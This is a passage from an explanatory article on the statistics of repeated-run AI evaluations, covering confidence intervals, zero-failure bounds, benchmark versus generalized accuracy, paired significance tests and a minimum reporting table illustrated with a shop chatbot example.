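This already includes both sources of variance. For measures with no simple formula, such as pass^5, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw M items at random from the study, allowing the same item to come up more than once, and recalculate the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Each drawn item must keep all its runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for example, draws from 507 business tasks and keeps all 20 outcomes of each.

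### What a few runs can prove

Five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success probability as low as 0.55, because a system with that probability would succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The usual estimate of the standard error is zero here because all the results are the same, so a report that relied on it would show no uncertainty.

The same reasoning gives a limit for failures. If a system fails with probability f, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the data leave open, which is about 3/n once n is at least 20 or so:

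| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models, all now dated, on about 225 risky prompts. With three runs per prompt at a temperature of zero, 82% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. With 20 to 100 runs per prompt, many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and models with similar scores in the three-run test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized after 20 to 50 runs.

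Three runs per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but they underestimate the number of prompts that ever fail. Broadwater's conclusion that short tests systematically underestimate failure rates is therefore true only of the second measure. A short test rarely identifies the prompts that fail occasionally. If a prompt causes a failure 5% of the time, three runs will miss it 86% of the time, and otherwise will usually suggest a failure rate of 33%.

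Rare failures matter most when they are serious. If the chatbot promised an unauthorised refund in one of every 1,000 conversations, and the shop had 2,000 conversations a day, it would make about two such promises daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, ideally on 3,000 different questions. Fifty runs on each of 60 questions would be much weaker evidence about new questions from customers. The shop can find problems sooner by adding questions designed to provoke a refund, but it should report those results separately, because including them would overstate the rate among ordinary customers. It should also count serious failures separately, since a good average can hide them. If 3,000 runs are too expensive, it may be wiser not to let the chatbot issue refunds.

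### The benchmark and the wider population

The standard errors so far describe the uncertainty in estimates of how well a system would do on new items of the same kind. Sometimes researchers only want to know how well it does on the items they have. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in that set.

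For benchmark accuracy, the variance between items no longer causes uncertainty, because the items would be the same in any repetition of the study:

Variance of benchmark accuracy = W / (N × M)

With five runs per task, the standard error is 0.010 for accuracy on the 87 professional tasks themselves and 0.042 for accuracy generalized to new tasks. More runs can bring the first error arbitrarily close to zero, but the second can't fall below 0.041 without new tasks. Treating every run as a separate item gives the wrong standard error in both cases. In the LeetCode study, it typically made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

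A shop that uses its chatbot only to fill in ten standard letters can treat those letters as the whole population. If the chatbot answers open questions from customers, the shop needs generalized accuracy, and therefore the wider interval. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better at the benchmark questions, but the data don't show that it would be better at others.

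Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's capability on a common scale. In an evaluation of 22 leading AI models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also distinguished between two kinds of task with similar average scores. A group of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from one question to another but were more consistent on each question, so the table problems were closer to System A and the logic problems to System B.

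### Comparing two systems

Small differences between systems' scores are often noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of 12 agent configurations on the same 500 software repair tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points between single runs could therefore easily be due to chance.

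A comparison is much more precise when both systems answer the same items and the researcher analyses the difference on each one. Hard items tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out:

Variance of the difference = (D + (W₁ + W₂) / N) / M

D is the variance between items in how much the two success probabilities differ, and W₁ and W₂ are the two systems' variances within items. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that the variance due to runs was usually larger than the variance due to items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% would need to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one run each. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

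Repeats are therefore much more useful for comparing two systems than for estimating the accuracy of one. Suppose W is 0.040 for each system and D is 0.020. Using five runs per item instead of one reduces the standard error of the difference by 40%, compared with 9% for the accuracy of a single system. A study would need about 870 items with one run per system, or about 310 items with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of three percentage points. The first design uses fewer runs, but the second may be more practical if items are hard to make.

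Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used two paired tests in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, a study of agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran each task three times before and after a change. McNemar's test looks only at whether an agent solved a task every time. If b tasks became fully reliable and c stopped being so:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 20 tasks improve and 8 get worse, χ² is 5.1. If 50 improve and 38 get worse, the net gain is still 12 tasks, but χ² is only 1.6, because a gap of 12 among 88 changes could easily arise by chance.

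The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also counts partial progress, such as a rise from one success in three to two. It ranks the changes by size, leaving out tasks with no change, and checks whether the improvements have higher ranks in total than chance would explain. Here are the results of rewriting the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, with asterisks for significant changes:

| Model | Accuracy | pass^3 | Net tasks that became fully reliable | Change in successes per task |
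|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | +48* | +0.33* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | +22* | +0.09 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | +9 | +0.14* |

The tests give different results for two of the three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly became more dependable on tasks it could already do, while Kimi 2.5 made partial progress on many tasks without becoming fully reliable on most of them. Researchers should choose their main test in advance, based on the decision the study is meant to inform, because reporting whichever test is significant raises the risk of a false positive. The rewritten instructions also drew on the programs that scored the tasks, so some of the gain may come from telling the agents what the scorer would check.

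The same tests showed that removing randomness can raise or lower pass^3. With greedy decoding and fixed-order arithmetic, it rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for an agent called OpenCUA but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for one built on a small Qwen model.

### A minimum report

A report should give results by item as well as the average. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents on delegated tasks, the overall success rate averaged 49% and differed by less than one percentage point across three runs. Yet 33% of the combinations of agent set-up and task changed outcome at least once, and the rest were split roughly evenly between those that always succeeded and those that never did. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports these three groups for each model, which takes only three columns.

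Here is a minimum report for the shop's three systems, with invented settings:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items × runs | 10 × 5 | 10 × 5 | 10 × 5 |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 60% (26–88%) | 60% (45–74%) | 60% (26–88%) |
| Items always right | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Items with mixed results | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Items always wrong | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Agreement between answers | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
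| Items with the same wrong answer in every run | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model version | A-2.1 | B-1.4 | C-3.0 |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Date of runs | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

A note should give the rule for counting two outputs as the same ("same value after converting units"), the quality criterion ("matches the shop's written policy"), who or what graded the outputs, and where to find the full prompts and outputs. It should also state that the intervals apply to new questions of the same kind.

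The intervals for A and C are wide because each system has only ten independent results, six right and four wrong, however often the shop repeats the questions. B's interval is narrower because it is based on 50 runs treated as independent. This is valid only because B was defined to have the same success probability on every question. With real data, ten questions would be far too few to establish that the probability is the same.

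### Matching the measures to the use

| Use | Most important measures | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended automation | Share of items always right; rate of serious failures | Items with the same wrong answer in every run |
| Drafts that a person reviews | Accuracy; time needed to correct a draft | Plausible errors that recur and that reviewers may miss |
| Idea generation | Number of different useful ideas over several runs | Share of outputs that meet the minimum standard |

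The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, more than any other model, but only 18% in every run. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks in every run, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on accuracy but second on this measure, at 47%, so at least three of the four models with higher accuracy were less dependable. A company that wanted to automate such tasks without supervision would do better with Claude Opus 5, though even that model failed more than half of them at least once. Kimi-K3 could suit someone who can easily check whether an attempt succeeded and retry if it failed.

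The shop could use the remedies described earlier: correcting A's four errors, voting over B's runs, or passing a question to a person when C's answers differ. Before relying on one, it should test the whole arrangement on new questions, because it chose the remedy to fit the results of the first ten.
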